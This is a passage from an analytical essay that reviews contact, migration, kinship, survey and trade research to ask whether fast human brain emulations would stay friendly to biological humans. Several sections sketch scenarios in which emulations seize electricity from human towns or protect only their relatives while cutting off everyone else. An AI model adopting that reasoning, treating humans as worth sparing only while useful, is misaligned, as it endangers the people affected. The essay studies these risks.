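An emulation would have the opposite advantage, because she would remember decades among many kinds of humans, far more contact than any experiment has provided. She would need to keep her goodwill rather than acquire it, and experiments give mixed results on how long goodwill lasts. Norwegian men who shared rooms with women during eight weeks of military training had more egalitarian attitudes afterward, but the difference had disappeared six months later. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed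 would live through six months in less than four and a half hours. But the Iraqi players were still training together after six months, and Clochard found no general decline with time. He warns that researchers may be more likely to follow up if the first results were good.

An emulated mind might become friendlier toward humans without seeing them herself. Psychologists have found that people can become friendlier toward another group just by learning that someone in their own group has a close friend there. A slow copy who ate with a human family could have this effect on the rest of her clan, as long as they still took an interest in her.

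### When friendly contact misleads

Friendly conversation gave the weaker group false hopes in the course-credit experiments by Tamar Saguy and her colleagues. The same 2009 paper included a survey of Arabs in Israel. Those with more Jewish friends tended to see Jews as fairer and to give less support to changes that would make the two groups more equal. The survey can't show whether the friendships or the attitudes came first, but together with the experiments it suggests that friendship can make people less watchful for unfair treatment.

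Emulations who were legally property might put off demanding rights because their owners were kind, and then learn that a kind owner could still sell them. Later, a retired human with a patient and honest emulated financial adviser might likewise see no reason to ask for legal safeguards.

Contact may also work less well on the stronger group. In Lebanon, Mousa and her colleagues randomly placed Lebanese and Syrian adolescents in mixed or separate classes for a 12-week support program. Those in mixed classes expressed less prejudice, but were five percentage points less likely to attend an event about the other group's culture. At youth camps in West Bengal, boys who had more teammates from the other religion were less willing to play with a stranger from it. According to Lowe, who worked on the camp study, the dominant group accounted for the drop in both studies, the Lebanese in the first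 and the Hindus in the second. The camps as a whole still improved relations for both religions, and the new friendships lasted at least a year. The problem seemed to be adding more members of the weaker group to each team.

### Allport's conditions at different speeds

The evidence for Allport's conditions is mixed. In Lowe's review, the face-to-face experiments that met all four conditions had slightly smaller effects than average. Clochard found smaller effects where participants had more of a common goal. But the experiments he compared differed in many other ways, and nearly all of them gave participants some common goal, so his result is little evidence about contact between rivals. In experiments that deliberately vary one condition, that condition usually helps.

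Researchers in Mexico tested the effect of equal status by having supporters of opposing parties answer trivia questions together for ten minutes. They told some pairs that both partners' answers would count equally, and others that only one partner's would count. Both groups became more tolerant at first, but the effect lasted only in the equal pairs. A law could give emulations and humans equal votes on the board of an electricity company, but it could not make them equally well prepared. Between weekly meetings, an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would have 19 subjective years to study the accounts. At five times human speed, she would have five weeks, an advantage similar to having a few good assistants. Ownership could instead give humans the higher status, since an emulation could hardly feel equal to a colleague who was entitled to delete her.

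Common goals would be easier to find. A human shareholder and an emulated employee both want their firm to prosper, and both lose if a rival takes its customers. They would also argue over how to divide the earnings, but the cricket experiment suggests this need not spoil the relationship. Lowe paid some players for their own performance and others for their team's, and having teammates from other castes helped about equally either way.

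A large difference in speed between emulated minds and humans would damage cooperation more than any other condition for successful contact. In a factory in West Bengal, Arkadev Ghosh randomly assigned Hindu workers to all-Hindu teams or to teams that included Muslims. Some teams did assembly-line work that required constant coordination, and others did jobs that required very little. Mixing the teams reduced output only in the assembly-line jobs, which were also the only jobs where it tended to improve Hindus' attitudes toward Muslims.

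With emulations, the delay from using a mixed team would depend on their speed. Suppose a job takes an hour at human speed, and a biological human does one minute of the work and an emulation does the rest, one after the other. If the emulation runs at five times human speed, the job takes 12.8 minutes, compared with 12 if an equally fast emulation does the human's part. An employer who valued good relations might accept that 7% delay. If the emulation runs at 1,000 times human speed, the job takes 63.5 seconds instead of 3.6, nearly 18 times as long, so no firm in a competitive market would keep the human on the team.

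Physical work would be an exception, because an emulated engineer supervising repairs would have to wait for much of the work whether or not the crew was human. Power stations and data centers need a lot of such work, so the places humans and emulations would have most reason to fight over might also be where they cooperate most closely.

Institutional support is the easiest condition for a government to supply, but it achieves little alone. Paluck, Green and Green judged that some authority had approved 26 of the 27 experiments they reviewed. The Norwegian army came close to meeting all four conditions when it housed recruits of different ethnic backgrounds together. The recruits had the same rank, shared tasks and obeyed the same officers. Living with members of ethnic minorities improved recruits' opinion of immigrants' work ethic, but not their view of whether immigrants made Norway a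 better place to live.

A broader program in Nigeria had better results. The aid organization Mercy Corps worked for 18 months in ten communities where farmers and herders were in conflict. It set up joint committees to spend $27,000 on projects such as wells, held public meetings, and provided mediation for local leaders. Residents there, most of whom had not taken part directly, reported better relations and more physical security than residents of five comparison communities. The researchers think the program changed what whole communities considered normal behavior, but the sample was only 15 communities, and nobody can tell which part of the program mattered. Humans and emulations could run a similar committee to buy backup generators for both hospitals and data centers. For emulations running at 1,000 times human speed, 18 months would be 1,500 subjective years, so the committee would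 have to stay influential while their customs changed many times.

Written messages would avoid some of the difficulty with speed. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed could answer each message without a delay that a human would notice, and work while she waited for his reply. Lowe found that online contact improved relations by about 0.25 standard deviations more than face-to-face contact did, and in six of the seven online experiments people only exchanged text. This may be because people felt less anxious online, but they may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear. Six of the seven online experiments paired supporters of opposing political parties. In one, Americans who discussed the 2020 election with someone from the other party still felt less hostile to that party three days later. The emulation would experience those three days as about eight years, and could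 forget a similar conversation in that time.

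## Surveys on who would upload and how emulations would be received

An emulation's goodwill toward humans would depend partly on whose brain was copied and partly on how humans treated her afterward. An emulation of a lifelong manipulator would have little goodwill to begin with, and even a kind person's emulation might lose hers if she found that a company owned her. Psychologists have surveyed people about uploading and about minds in computers, but these surveys were hypothetical because no real emulation existed.

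### Who approves of uploading

*What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies with 952 people in the United States and Finland. Participants read about a scientist who sends tiny machines into his brain. The machines replace his neurons one at a time with simulated ones, until his body collapses and he wakes up inside a computer. Participants then judged his actions, for example by rating the statement "The scientist acted in a morally correct fashion".

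Science fiction fans approved more in all four studies, and people who cared about moral purity approved less. In one study, some participants read that the scientist had moved into an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee instead of a computer. The destination made no detectable difference, though only about 40 people read each version.

People who feared death more also approved more of uploading, by about 0.15 points on a seven-point scale for each extra point of fear. Only one study measured this, and the link was no longer statistically reliable once the researchers accounted for how easily sexual matters disgusted people. If the link is real, the first emulations might include many people who were unusually determined to go on living and would be especially afraid of being switched off.

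Some writers on AI safety fear that selfish, callous people would be the most eager to upload and would use their new abilities to dominate everyone else. Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021), in *The dark path to eternal life*, gave a similar story to 1,007 English speakers and measured several traits. These included Machiavellianism, a cold and calculating readiness to manipulate people, and utilitarianism, which they measured by asking whether it was acceptable to kill or injure one person to save others.

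| Trait | Correlation with approval of uploading | Share of variation in approval |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.26 | 7% |
| Machiavellianism | 0.18 | 3% |
| Psychopathy | 0.15 | 2% |
| Narcissism | −0.01 | 0% |
| Sexual disgust | −0.32 | 10% |

A correlation of 0.18 would matter little if many people uploaded. Assuming both traits follow bell curves, if the more approving half of the population uploaded, about 56% of them would be more Machiavellian than the typical person. If only the most approving 1% uploaded, their average Machiavellianism would be about half a standard deviation above everyone else's.

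The researchers had predicted a link with psychopathy and tried Machiavellianism only after that link proved weak, so the result needs replication before anyone relies on it. The 2018 studies found no link with Honesty-Humility, a trait that includes a lack of interest in manipulating others. But only 160 people took that test, and a sample of that size would miss a correlation of 0.18 more than a third of the time.

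The story may also explain part of the result, because the scientist uploads himself without waiting for the permits that human experiments require. Machiavellian readers might approve simply because they don't mind rule-breaking.

### Who would volunteer

People can approve of a scientist's choice to upload and still not want to upload themselves. Fortune (2023) reported a survey in which 41% of Americans with household incomes above $250,000 said they would download their brains onto a computer to live forever, compared with 19% of those with incomes below $50,000. The study behind *Our Futures in Mind Uploading* used a website that told the stories of two fictional uploaded people. It found that more people than in earlier years would upload if their bodies were dying, though the stories may have made visitors more sympathetic.

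Religion might deter some people from uploading. According to *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, approval was lowest among people who believed in a soul or an afterlife and also felt strongly that their lives mattered. Early emulations might therefore be richer and less religious than the people who stayed in their bodies, which could cause conflict between the two groups beyond competition for electricity. Rich volunteers would also own houses and shares and have relatives in ordinary bodies, so they would have good reasons to want existing property law kept in place.

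These answers are a poor guide to how many people would actually upload. "Living forever" sounds attractive when nobody mentions the price, the chance of a faulty copy or the destruction of the original brain. A dying patient would have much less to lose than a healthy person, so the first volunteers might be mostly old or ill, whatever their politics or personality.

### Docility, skill and loyalty

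Volunteers' motives would matter less if employers decided whom to copy. Caplan expects employers to choose docile people. As Hanson describes Caplan's view, employers with a billion candidates would no longer have to sacrifice skill to get docility. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that a few actors, musicians, athletes and writers already serve the whole world. He argued that their employers can choose from everyone alive, yet these stars are not especially docile.

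If skill follows a bell curve and is unrelated to docility, an employer who insists on docility gives up about 1.25 standard deviations of skill. The most skilled of a billion people is about 6 standard deviations above average. An employer who considered only the most docile person in every thousand would still have a million candidates, the best of whom would be about 4.75 standard deviations above average. An employer might accept that loss in a bookkeeper but probably not in a chip designer, because rival firms could hire someone noticeably better. The loss would be larger if docile people were also less inventive.

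A government staffing an army would care more about loyalty. It might copy a decorated sergeant who had turned down bribes. Her copies would start out devoted to their country, including its biological citizens, and hostile to its enemies, whether biological or emulated. Selecting for loyalty would divide emulations by nationality, at least until they had served together long enough to care more about one another than about the government.

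Employers who chose purely for skill would take a different risk. They might make a million copies of a Machiavellian candidate with excellent results before anyone noticed how she treated people.

### Would people believe an emulation was conscious?

*Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* describes five experiments in which 3,455 people imagined meeting future AI systems that looked and behaved exactly like humans. On average, participants thought these systems were about as conscious as an ant, and far less conscious than a chimpanzee. They gave higher ratings when they read that a system was an exact digital copy of a human brain, when it had a body, when experts considered it conscious, or when they formed an emotional connection with it. Ratings rose most when the AI had gradually changed from a human and kept that person's memories.

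Humans might therefore treat an emulation differently depending on how technicians made her. A grandmother whose neurons they had replaced one by one, with her family at her bedside, would fit the most persuasive description. The five-hundredth copy of an accountant, made for one afternoon's work, would have the same kind of mind but might get much less sympathy.

Participants also disagreed widely about the most advanced systems. An average rating of 20 out of 100 could mean that everyone answered 20, or that a fifth of people answered 100 and the rest answered zero. In the second case, millions of people would think that deleting an emulation was murder.

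People may also behave better than their beliefs suggest. In PRISM's interview *A Future with Digital Minds?*, the psychologist Lucius Caviola discusses the surprising finding that people refused to harm AI in economic games even when they explicitly believed it wasn't conscious. But an employer deciding whether to pay a million emulations would have much more at stake than a player in one of these games.

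Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024), in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, introduced the first nationally representative survey on AI that can feel. According to the Sentience Institute, where most of the researchers work, 38% of American adults in 2023 supported legal rights for sentient AI, and 69% supported banning it. At least 7% must have supported both, which is consistent because someone can oppose creating such minds and still want to protect any that exist. If a ban covered emulations, people might make them secretly or abroad. Those emulations would be illegal from the start, and they might be erased if they complained to the police about an owner.

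In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts on computer systems with subjective experience. The median expert gave a 50% chance that someone would create such a system by 2050. The experts thought brain simulations were the most likely to be capable of experience, but that AI trained by machine learning would probably be the first to have it. They expected moderate public support within a decade for protecting such minds from harm, but only limited support for full civil rights. If the law followed public opinion, an emulation's owner could sell her but not torture her, as with a dog.

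These forecasts concern emulations only indirectly, because the experts answered the questions about rights on the assumption that the first such mind was a machine-learning system built by 2040. The public might be more generous to an emulation of someone who had once been a neighbor. The experts were also more interested in the subject than most people. In the PRISM interview, Caviola raised the possibility of selection bias and noted that the survey was long, which probably discouraged people who thought the subject was silly.

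### The argument over slavery

Caplan argued in 2016 that most emulations would effectively be slaves. He expected that most people would not consider emulations human, and that the law would therefore not treat them as human. Humans would at first control whose brains they copied and the conditions in which the copies woke, and would enslave them out of self-interest if nothing prevented it. He thought the only selfish reason to treat workers better was uncertainty about what they could do, which copying would remove. An owner could make a few dozen copies, threaten them with death to see how much they could achieve, and then punish any other copy that achieved less.

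Caplan also doubts that emulations would be conscious, so he considers this a wonderful outcome, in which humans are rich and safe and nobody suffers. A reader objected that threats of pain would work only on something that could feel it. Caplan can answer that an accurate emulation would behave as if frightened whether or not it felt anything. This would reassure only owners who were sure he was right about consciousness, and it would not protect humans, since a slave that merely behaved as if angry could still cut off the power.

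In a later post, Caplan predicted that people would treat emulations worse than they treat other mammals, and more like characters in a video game. He thinks slavery is rare today largely because of sympathy. He argues that Americans would not enslave Canadians even if it were profitable, and that hardly any would consider it.

Hanson thinks slavery is rare mostly because it pays badly in a modern economy. In *My Caplan Turing Test*, on Overcoming Bias, he cites research suggesting that owners treated slaves with complex jobs less harshly because they needed to motivate them, and that more cruelty would not have earned the owners much more. An overseer can count the cotton a slave picks but can't easily tell whether an engineer is withholding her best idea. Hanson adds that extreme docility would be worth its cost only if emulations rebelled often and their rebellions were expensive, and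 in that case employers would do better with free workers.

Hanson could also argue that an owner would gain little by enslaving emulations, because in his scenario they earn barely more than they cost to run. If an hour of an emulation's work sells for $1 and her hardware costs 98 cents, an owner could take only the 2 cents she would keep if she were free. Slavery would be much more tempting if emulations earned far more than their running costs, as the first few copies of a brilliant surgeon might. Low wages also would not stop an owner from deleting workers who wanted to retire.

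Caplan is confident that owners would know their workers' abilities, but this depends on how fast the emulations run. Peter McCluskey pointed out in a comment that a human who checked on fast emulations once a day would leave them alone for several subjective years at a time, like sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries. The owner could appoint emulated overseers, but someone would have to check on them too.

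If Caplan is right about sympathy, the surveys are worrying because a public that sees an advanced AI as an ant might not object to owning one. Public opinion matters less in skilled work if Hanson is right, but emulations doing simple, easily measured work would still be in danger.

### The bet

In 2017 Hanson used a survey by Gray, Gray and Wegner, in which people rated the minds of 13 characters, to try to settle part of the argument. The capacity for experience explained 88% of the variation in the ratings, and agency another 8%. Hanson concluded on Overcoming Bias that people judge how human something is by a few broad qualities, and that its material matters little. He thought the robot in the survey had scored badly because people assumed it felt no pain, pleasure or rage, and that an articulate emulation could soon persuade them that she felt such things.

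He offered to bet $10,000 at even odds on a larger survey that included robot characters like those in *Westworld* and *Battlestar Galactica*. He predicted that people would want to avoid hurting characters that acted as if they had feelings.

Caplan declined on Econlib. He put little weight on any single paper about such a strange topic, and he thought survey answers would not predict behavior, since most people who endorse vegetarianism still eat meat. He offered to bet instead that no country with more than 10 million people would give any AI the right to quit its job, and that the United States would not extend the Thirteenth Amendment, which bans slavery, to AIs. Hanson would pay immediately, and Caplan would pay him if either event happened while both men were alive. Caplan was willing to raise the odds to make up for the short time frame.

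Two days later, Hanson offered anyone a revised bet, again for $10,000 at even odds. The bet was on the next published survey of similar size and quality with at least twice as many characters. Hanson would win if two factors explained more than 80% of the variation and neither was mainly about what the characters were made of.

Hanson could win that bet and still be wrong about emulations. If people believed that no machine could feel anything, they would rate every machine low on pain, pleasure, fear and joy. A statistical analysis could then find a single factor for experience and no separate factor for material, even though material caused the low ratings. The original survey also included only one robot, too few to show whether people have a general prejudice against machines.

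The newer experiments come closer to testing the disagreement, because their imaginary AI systems behaved exactly like humans. The very low ratings support Caplan's view of what people would believe. But people in economic games refused to harm AI, which fits Hanson's original prediction better. Their refusal also goes against the comparison with vegetarians, because they acted more kindly than their stated beliefs required.

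Caplan's proposed bet is about the law, which matters more than opinion to someone who wants to quit her job. But the bet covers every kind of AI, so he could lose because of a law about chatbots, or win because nobody emulated a human in his lifetime.

### Opinions about people nobody has met

A reader of Caplan's post thought surveys might err in the opposite direction, because people who call emulations mere programs would change their minds after a short conversation with one. Participants gave higher ratings after forming an emotional connection, which offers some support for this. But most people would know very fast emulations only through slower copies, recordings and news reports. The first emulation's behavior, whether charming or murderous, could change public opinion more than any difference these surveys have measured.

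Opinions could also change once people had money at stake. A respondent who supports rights for sentient AI has not yet had to vote on freeing emulated workers whose labor funds her pension. Owners would have a motive to decide that their workers felt nothing, and relatives of uploaded people would have a motive to insist otherwise.

If humans divided in this way, enslaved emulations would have biological allies, as enslaved Americans had white abolitionists. The emulations might then blame their owners rather than biological humans in general. It would be harder for them to make that distinction if the law allowed every biological human to own an emulation and no emulation to own herself.

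## Studies of how attachment to kin and homeland fades

The first emulations would have living parents, partners and children, and an emulation who loved her mother would hesitate to cut off the electricity in her mother's town. Nobody knows how long that love would last, but psychologists have studied what makes people treat someone as family and what happens to relationships after a move. Surveys of migrants also show how ties to a homeland change over decades and generations.

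### How people recognize kin

Hamilton's rule describes when natural selection favors helping a relative, but people can't see one another's genes, so they must identify relatives some other way. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, proposed that the brain estimates how closely related each familiar person is, mainly from two cues. The first is having seen one's own mother care for that person as a newborn. Younger siblings can't use this cue for older ones, because they weren't yet born. The second is how many years the two people lived together while growing up.

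The researchers asked 154 young people about 287 of their siblings. Participants reported how many favors they had done each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney to that sibling. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 16. When participants had not seen their mother care for the sibling as a baby, the score rose with the number of years they had lived together, with a correlation of 0.41. When they had seen it, the average score was higher (8.49 compared with 6.97) and the number of years together made almost no difference. It took about 14 to 18 years of living together to match the effect of having seen this care.

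The researchers assumed, without asking, that participants had watched their mother care for a sibling as a baby if they had lived with that sibling since the sibling's birth and were certain they had the same mother. The results are also only correlations, though it seems unlikely that they arose because stable homes produce kinder people. Participants who had lived longer with their siblings were not more generous to everyone, as that explanation would predict.

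Shared residence also predicted altruism better than participants' beliefs about whether a sibling was genetically related to them, even for siblings they believed were adopted or step-siblings. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* likewise found that living together influenced sibling relations more than genetic relatedness did.

An accurate emulation of a woman would keep whatever her brain had recorded about her brother. She might decide she no longer shared any genes with him, or had any genes at all, and still feel he was family. She would never have seen her mother nursing one of her own copies, or lived with one as a child. But the copies would look like her, and experiments that manipulated facial resemblance suggest that people are kinder to those who resemble them.

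At 1,000 times human speed, emulated colleagues could live together for 14 to 18 subjective years in less than a calendar week. That might not make them feel like siblings. Lieberman and her colleagues counted only the years lived together before age 18, and expected living together to lose its importance as a cue of kinship once parents stopped caring for their children.

### Friends and relatives after a move

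*Managing Relationship Decay* (Roberts and Dunbar, 2015) followed 25 students from an English city for 18 months as they left school for university or work. At the beginning, middle and end of the study, the students rated how close they felt to each of their friends and relatives, 1,291 people in all. On average, they became less close to their friends and closer to their relatives.

The researchers also asked whom the students would turn to in a crisis and whose death would devastate them. Of the 142 friends the students named at the start, 69 (49%) were still named after 18 months, compared with 102 of 145 relatives (70%). Old and close friendships faded as much as newer and weaker ones. Friendships lasted better when people put more effort into them. For women this mostly meant talking more often, and for men it meant doing more things together.

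Students who went to university grew less close to their old friends whether they left the city or stayed, and those who left grew closer to their relatives, so distance was not the main problem. But students who had made more new friends by the ninth month grew less close to both old friends and relatives over the next nine months. An emulation would probably make nearly all her new friends among people who could keep up with her, so her family would face the same competition from new friends.

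The students were all about 18. If they were running at 1,000 times human speed, 18 months would last only 13 hours for their families. They could also phone home whenever they liked, so the study doesn't show that family ties survive long silences. Its scale could hardly have measured this, because the lowest rating, 1, meant "someone you never see or hear from", which left no clear answer for a student who adored an uncle she had lost touch with.

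### Fading within one life

Surveys of migrants cover longer periods. Waldinger (2007), in *Between Here and There*, used a telephone survey of 1,429 Latino immigrants in the United States to compare recent arrivals with people who had been there for decades:

| | Under 10 years in the US | 30 years or more |
|---|---|---|
| Phone their native country at least weekly | 62% | 19% |
| Send money to relatives there | 63% | About a third |
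| Call their native country their "real homeland" | 69% | 32% |
| Plan to stay in the US for good | 51% | 85% |

The survey compared immigrants who had been in the country for different lengths of time, rather than following the same people for 30 years. Cubans made up an unusually large share of the longest-settled group, and American law restricted their visits and the money they could send, so some of the decline reflects the dispute between the American and Cuban governments. About 94% of immigrants still described themselves as Mexican, Cuban or whatever they had been before they left, and that share hardly changed with time in the country.

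Waldinger's later paper, *Foreign Detachment* (2014), explains why these ties often grow stronger before they weaken. Migrants who have learned the language and found better work can send more money and afford more visits. Over time, their closest relatives join them or die, and they spend more of their income on their own households. Phone calls about money also cause resentment on both sides, because migrants hear endless demands and people at home hear "a familiar voice grow foreign and cold".

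Emulations' ties might follow the same course. An emulation with a good income could pay for her parents' care and keep in close touch at first. If her husband and sister then uploaded, most of her family would be emulations too. If her mother also uploaded, even out of love for her, she would lose one of her strongest reasons to care what happened to biological humans.

The migrants Waldinger studied also tended to imagine their old home as it was when they left, though it had kept changing. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would instead find her old home almost unchanged. She could return to her mother after 30 subjective years and find that only 11 days had passed. That might make it easier to resume the relationship, or it might make her feel how far she had moved on.

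At that speed, an emulation would experience the equivalent of a 60-year stay abroad in 22 calendar days, so even the longest-settled migrants are a guide to only the first few weeks of its life. Nobody has lived long enough to show whether a person still loves her mother after 500 years.

### Fading between generations

Migrants' descendants lose touch in a different way. Lopez, Gonzalez-Barrera and López (2017), in *Hispanic Identity Fades Across Generations as Immigrant Connections Fall Away*, combined two surveys by the Pew Research Center, one of 1,500 Hispanic adults and one of 401 adults who had Hispanic ancestors but did not consider themselves Hispanic:

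| Generation | Call themselves Hispanic, among people with Hispanic ancestry | Feel connected to the family's country of origin, among those who call themselves Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrants | 97% | 82% |
| Their children | 92% | 69% |
| Their grandchildren | 77% | 44% for grandchildren and later generations together |
| Later generations | 50% | |

The last column overstates the connection because it leaves out people who no longer called themselves Hispanic, only 34% of whom felt connected to their family's country of origin. Marriage outside the group probably contributed to the decline. Among married people who called themselves Hispanic, 93% of immigrants had a Hispanic spouse, compared with 35% of the third generation.

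Of the people who didn't use the label, 81% told Lopez and colleagues that they had never thought of themselves as Hispanic. They had no memories of Mexico or Cuba to forget, and many had parents who seldom talked about their heritage. An emulation copied as an adult would remember her human life, so she would resemble the immigrants in this respect.

How attached emulations felt as a population would therefore depend on which saved states employers copied. If employers always copied the original scans, every new worker would be like a newly arrived immigrant. But employers would often want experienced workers, and a copy of someone who had worked for 50 subjective years would start with those 50 years of experience. Only emulations who had grown up in a virtual world from infancy would be a true second generation, and Hanson expects few of them.

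Such children might still acquire some loyalty from their parents. *Inheriting the Homeland?*, a study of immigrants' adult children in Los Angeles, found that upbringing strongly affected their ties to their parents' country. Parents passed on some skills, loyalties and connections but not others, so an emulated child might learn to love her biological grandmother without caring about humans in general.

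*Severed or Sustained Attachments?*, another study of immigrants' children, measured their visits to their parents' homelands, the money they sent there and which country they considered home. More than half of the Laotians and Cambodians were still not American citizens and had no passport from any country, yet these two groups were the most likely to call the United States home. Emulations might likewise come to feel at home among other emulations long before any government recognized their rights.

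Attachment does not always decline steadily. *Transnationalism and intergenerational change* found that ties to Turkey weakened over three generations of families in Western Europe, but not in every respect. The grandchildren remained involved with Turkey, largely regardless of how well they had integrated, and their parents' example influenced their involvement a good deal.

### The arithmetic of family contact

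A migrant can usually find an hour to talk to her mother, but an emulation's mother would have few hours to offer relative to the time the emulation experiences. At 1,000 times human speed, a weekly call would come once every 19 subjective years, or about five times in a subjective century of work. To hear from her mother once a subjective week, the emulation would need a call every ten minutes, day and night.

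Copying would make this worse. A mother with 1,000 copies of her daughter could give each one only a thousandth of the attention she might give to one daughter. If she spent two hours a day on the phone and gave each copy ten minutes, she would need about 83 days to speak to them all.

| Arrangement | Subjective time between calls at 5 times human speed | At 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
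| One emulation, daily call | 5 days | 2.7 years |
| One emulation, weekly call | 5 weeks | 19 years |
| 1,000 copies, two hours of calls a day | 14 months | 228 years |

A single emulation running at five times human speed could have a fairly ordinary relationship with her mother, as many adults do who live in another city. The thousand copies could share recordings of the calls, but most of them would be hearing their mother talk to someone else.

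The mother would also stay alive throughout. Waldinger observes that obligations to aging parents can keep migrants sending money and visiting long after they have settled elsewhere. Those obligations normally end within a few decades. But if the mother had 20 calendar years left, her fast daughter would live through 20,000 subjective years in that time. The mother would see her daughter age by 19 years between one Sunday and the next, and might be the first to feel that she was talking to a stranger.

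If an emulated daughter is copied a thousand times, her mother has to divide her attention among the copies, but each copy still loves her mother as much as before. All thousand might be prepared to protect her, but they would be protecting only one woman. If emulations descended from 300 people, and each of those people had 20 living relatives, about the average in Roberts and Dunbar's study, family love would cover 6,000 people, or roughly one in every 1.3 million biological humans. Emulations who wanted the power stations could give those 6,000 people their own generators and cut off everyone else.

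The first emulations might have closer ties to humanity as a whole if many different people uploaded. A million volunteers with 20 relatives each would have up to 20 million relatives spread across many towns, so it would be much harder to cut off a town without hurting some volunteer's family.

### Keeping the attachment alive

An emulation who slowed to human speed to see her family for an hour every Sunday would lose less than 1% of her working time. To see her mother for an hour every subjective week, she would have to spend 60 of every 70 calendar minutes at human speed, and she would do only about a seventh as much work as her colleagues. Her mother would also have to be available almost constantly.

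She could instead go back to an earlier saved state. A state saved last Sunday, just after dinner with her family, would be 19 subjective years younger than her current self, and her mother would have aged only a week since then. A clan that restarted its members every week could keep their affection for the family fresh indefinitely. But each member would lose 19 years of friendships, skills and memories at each restart, which most people would consider far too much to give up for a clearer memory of a dinner.

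A clan might also treat loyalty to its biological relatives as a duty, whatever its members felt. The Pew surveys suggest that people find such duties easier to endorse than to carry out. Although 88% of Hispanics thought it important for future generations to speak Spanish, only 24% of those in the third generation or later were bilingual. By copying only members who kept in touch with their biological relatives, a clan could enforce its rule more strictly than most families can.

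Attachment can also revive without a rule. Among the immigrants Waldinger studied, 21% of those who had been in the United States for ten years or less had visited their native country in the past two years, compared with 48% of those who had been there for 20 to 29 years. The longer-settled immigrants had had more time to become citizens, which let them leave and return freely. Descendants of emigrants sometimes renew old ties too, as when Americans visit the Irish villages their great-grandparents left. Retired emulations, with more free time and less reason to run fast, might become interested in their biological families again.

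### Indifference without hostility

The migrants who phoned home less did not generally come to dislike their native country. Waldinger asked immigrants to compare it with the United States on moral values, race relations and political traditions. They strongly preferred American political traditions but were divided on moral values, and their answers did not vary much with how long they had been away. His later paper describes most migrants as "largely indifferent" to politics in their homeland. When people with Hispanic ancestors explained why they didn't consider themselves Hispanic, the most common reasons were mixed or distant ancestry, little contact with Hispanic relatives, and not speaking Spanish or having any link to the culture, none of which involves hostility toward the group.

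Some emigrants hate the governments they fled, but usually because of what those governments did to them. Time alone would more likely make an emulation stop thinking about humans than make her want to hurt them.

In the formula for group motives, fading attachment would lower *γ*, the weight a person gives to outsiders, toward zero but not below it. At zero, an emulation would give up nothing to harm a human town, but she would take all its electricity for the slightest benefit to herself. The townspeople's safety would depend on whether they were useful to her or could make her lose more from the theft than she gained.

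## Historical data on trade, dependence and expropriation

An emulation who no longer loved anyone in a human town might still choose not to cut off its electricity if she made money there. People have hoped that trade would protect them in this way since at least the eighteenth century, when Montesquieu wrote that it naturally leads nations to peace. Many pairs of groups in history profited from trading despite having little affection for each other, and economists have measured how often one attacked the other anyway.

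### Trade between states

Many statistical studies have found that countries that trade more with each other fight each other less, but a few have found the opposite. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Make Trade Not War?*, point out that either result can mislead. Neighbors both trade and quarrel more, so a study that ignores distance can make trade look dangerous. Good relations also increase trade, which can make trade look safer than it is. The long-run record is also mixed. World trade and armed disputes both increased before 1914 and both fell between the world wars, but after 1945 trade grew while disputes became rarer.

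Their own explanation separates a country's trade with its rival from its trade with everyone else. Like Fearon, they think talks can fail because neither side knows the other's real strength. The more the two countries would lose by fighting, the less likely such a failure is. Trade between them increases that loss, while trade with other countries reduces it because each side can then replace the other as a supplier and customer.

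Martin and his colleagues tested this on armed disputes between 1950 and 2000, from shows of force to full wars. For countries less than 1,000 kilometers apart, they estimated the chance of a dispute in 2000 and what it would have been if trade had stayed at its 1970 level:

| Level of trade | Average chance of an armed dispute in 2000 |
|---|---|
| Actual levels in 2000 | 4.46% |
| Trade with each other at its 1970 level | 4.81% |
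| Trade with the rest of the world at its 1970 level | 3.41% |
| Both at their 1970 levels | 3.67% |

Thirty years of globalization therefore made disputes between close neighbors about a fifth more likely, but hardly changed the risk for countries more than 2,000 kilometers apart. The effect of trade with the rest of the world held up in many checks. The evidence that trade between rivals promotes peace was statistically weaker, which Martin and colleagues attribute to poor trade data for countries in conflict.

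Humans and emulations would be very close neighbors, and at first humans might be the emulations' main customers. But emulations would sell more and more to one another as they multiplied. Suppose humans and emulations begin by buying equal amounts of emulated work. If emulations' purchases double every month for a year while humans' purchases grow a hundredfold, the human share falls from half to 2.4%. Emulations could then lose all their human customers with little effect on their total sales.

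*Civil Wars and International Trade* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2008) found that openness to foreign trade may deter the most destructive civil wars, because they would put that trade at risk. But it may make smaller conflicts more likely, because foreign trading partners can replace domestic ones. Emulations with customers all over the world might likewise avoid a general war with humans but be willing to rob a single human town.

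Dale Copeland, a political scientist, argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that the trade a country expects matters more in decisions about war than the trade it has now. A country that depends on imports and expects them to continue has a lot to lose by fighting. If it expects its suppliers to cut it off, the same dependence gives it a reason to attack while it still can. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States until the summer of 1941, when the American government froze Japanese assets and the shipments stopped. Japan's leaders then decided to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies, and attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet from interfering.

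Emulations would depend on electricity even more than Japan depended on oil. By Copeland's reasoning, that could make them very peaceful toward the humans who ran the power stations, as long as they felt sure of the supply. A politician's proposal to cut off their power could do almost as much harm as actually cutting it off. Likewise, if humans expected emulations to stop needing them soon, the current volume of trade would do little to reassure them, and they would face the commitment problem that can make a declining power attack first.

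### Hindus and Muslims in Indian ports

Trade has often failed to protect the people who made their living from it. Chinese merchants in Indonesia, South Asians in East Africa and Jews in much of Europe did useful business with their neighbors but still suffered violence or lost their property. In *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, Jha (2013) asked why Muslim merchants in medieval Indian ports did so much better.

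From about the eighth century to the seventeenth, Muslims dominated trade across the Indian Ocean. Pilgrims to Mecca carried goods to sell, and their gathering became the world's largest textile market. Hindus could not enter it. They couldn't steal the Muslims' trading network because it consisted of relationships, and building another one that large would have cost too much. Overland trade was easier to copy because Hindu merchants could divide a long route into short stages and take over each one separately.

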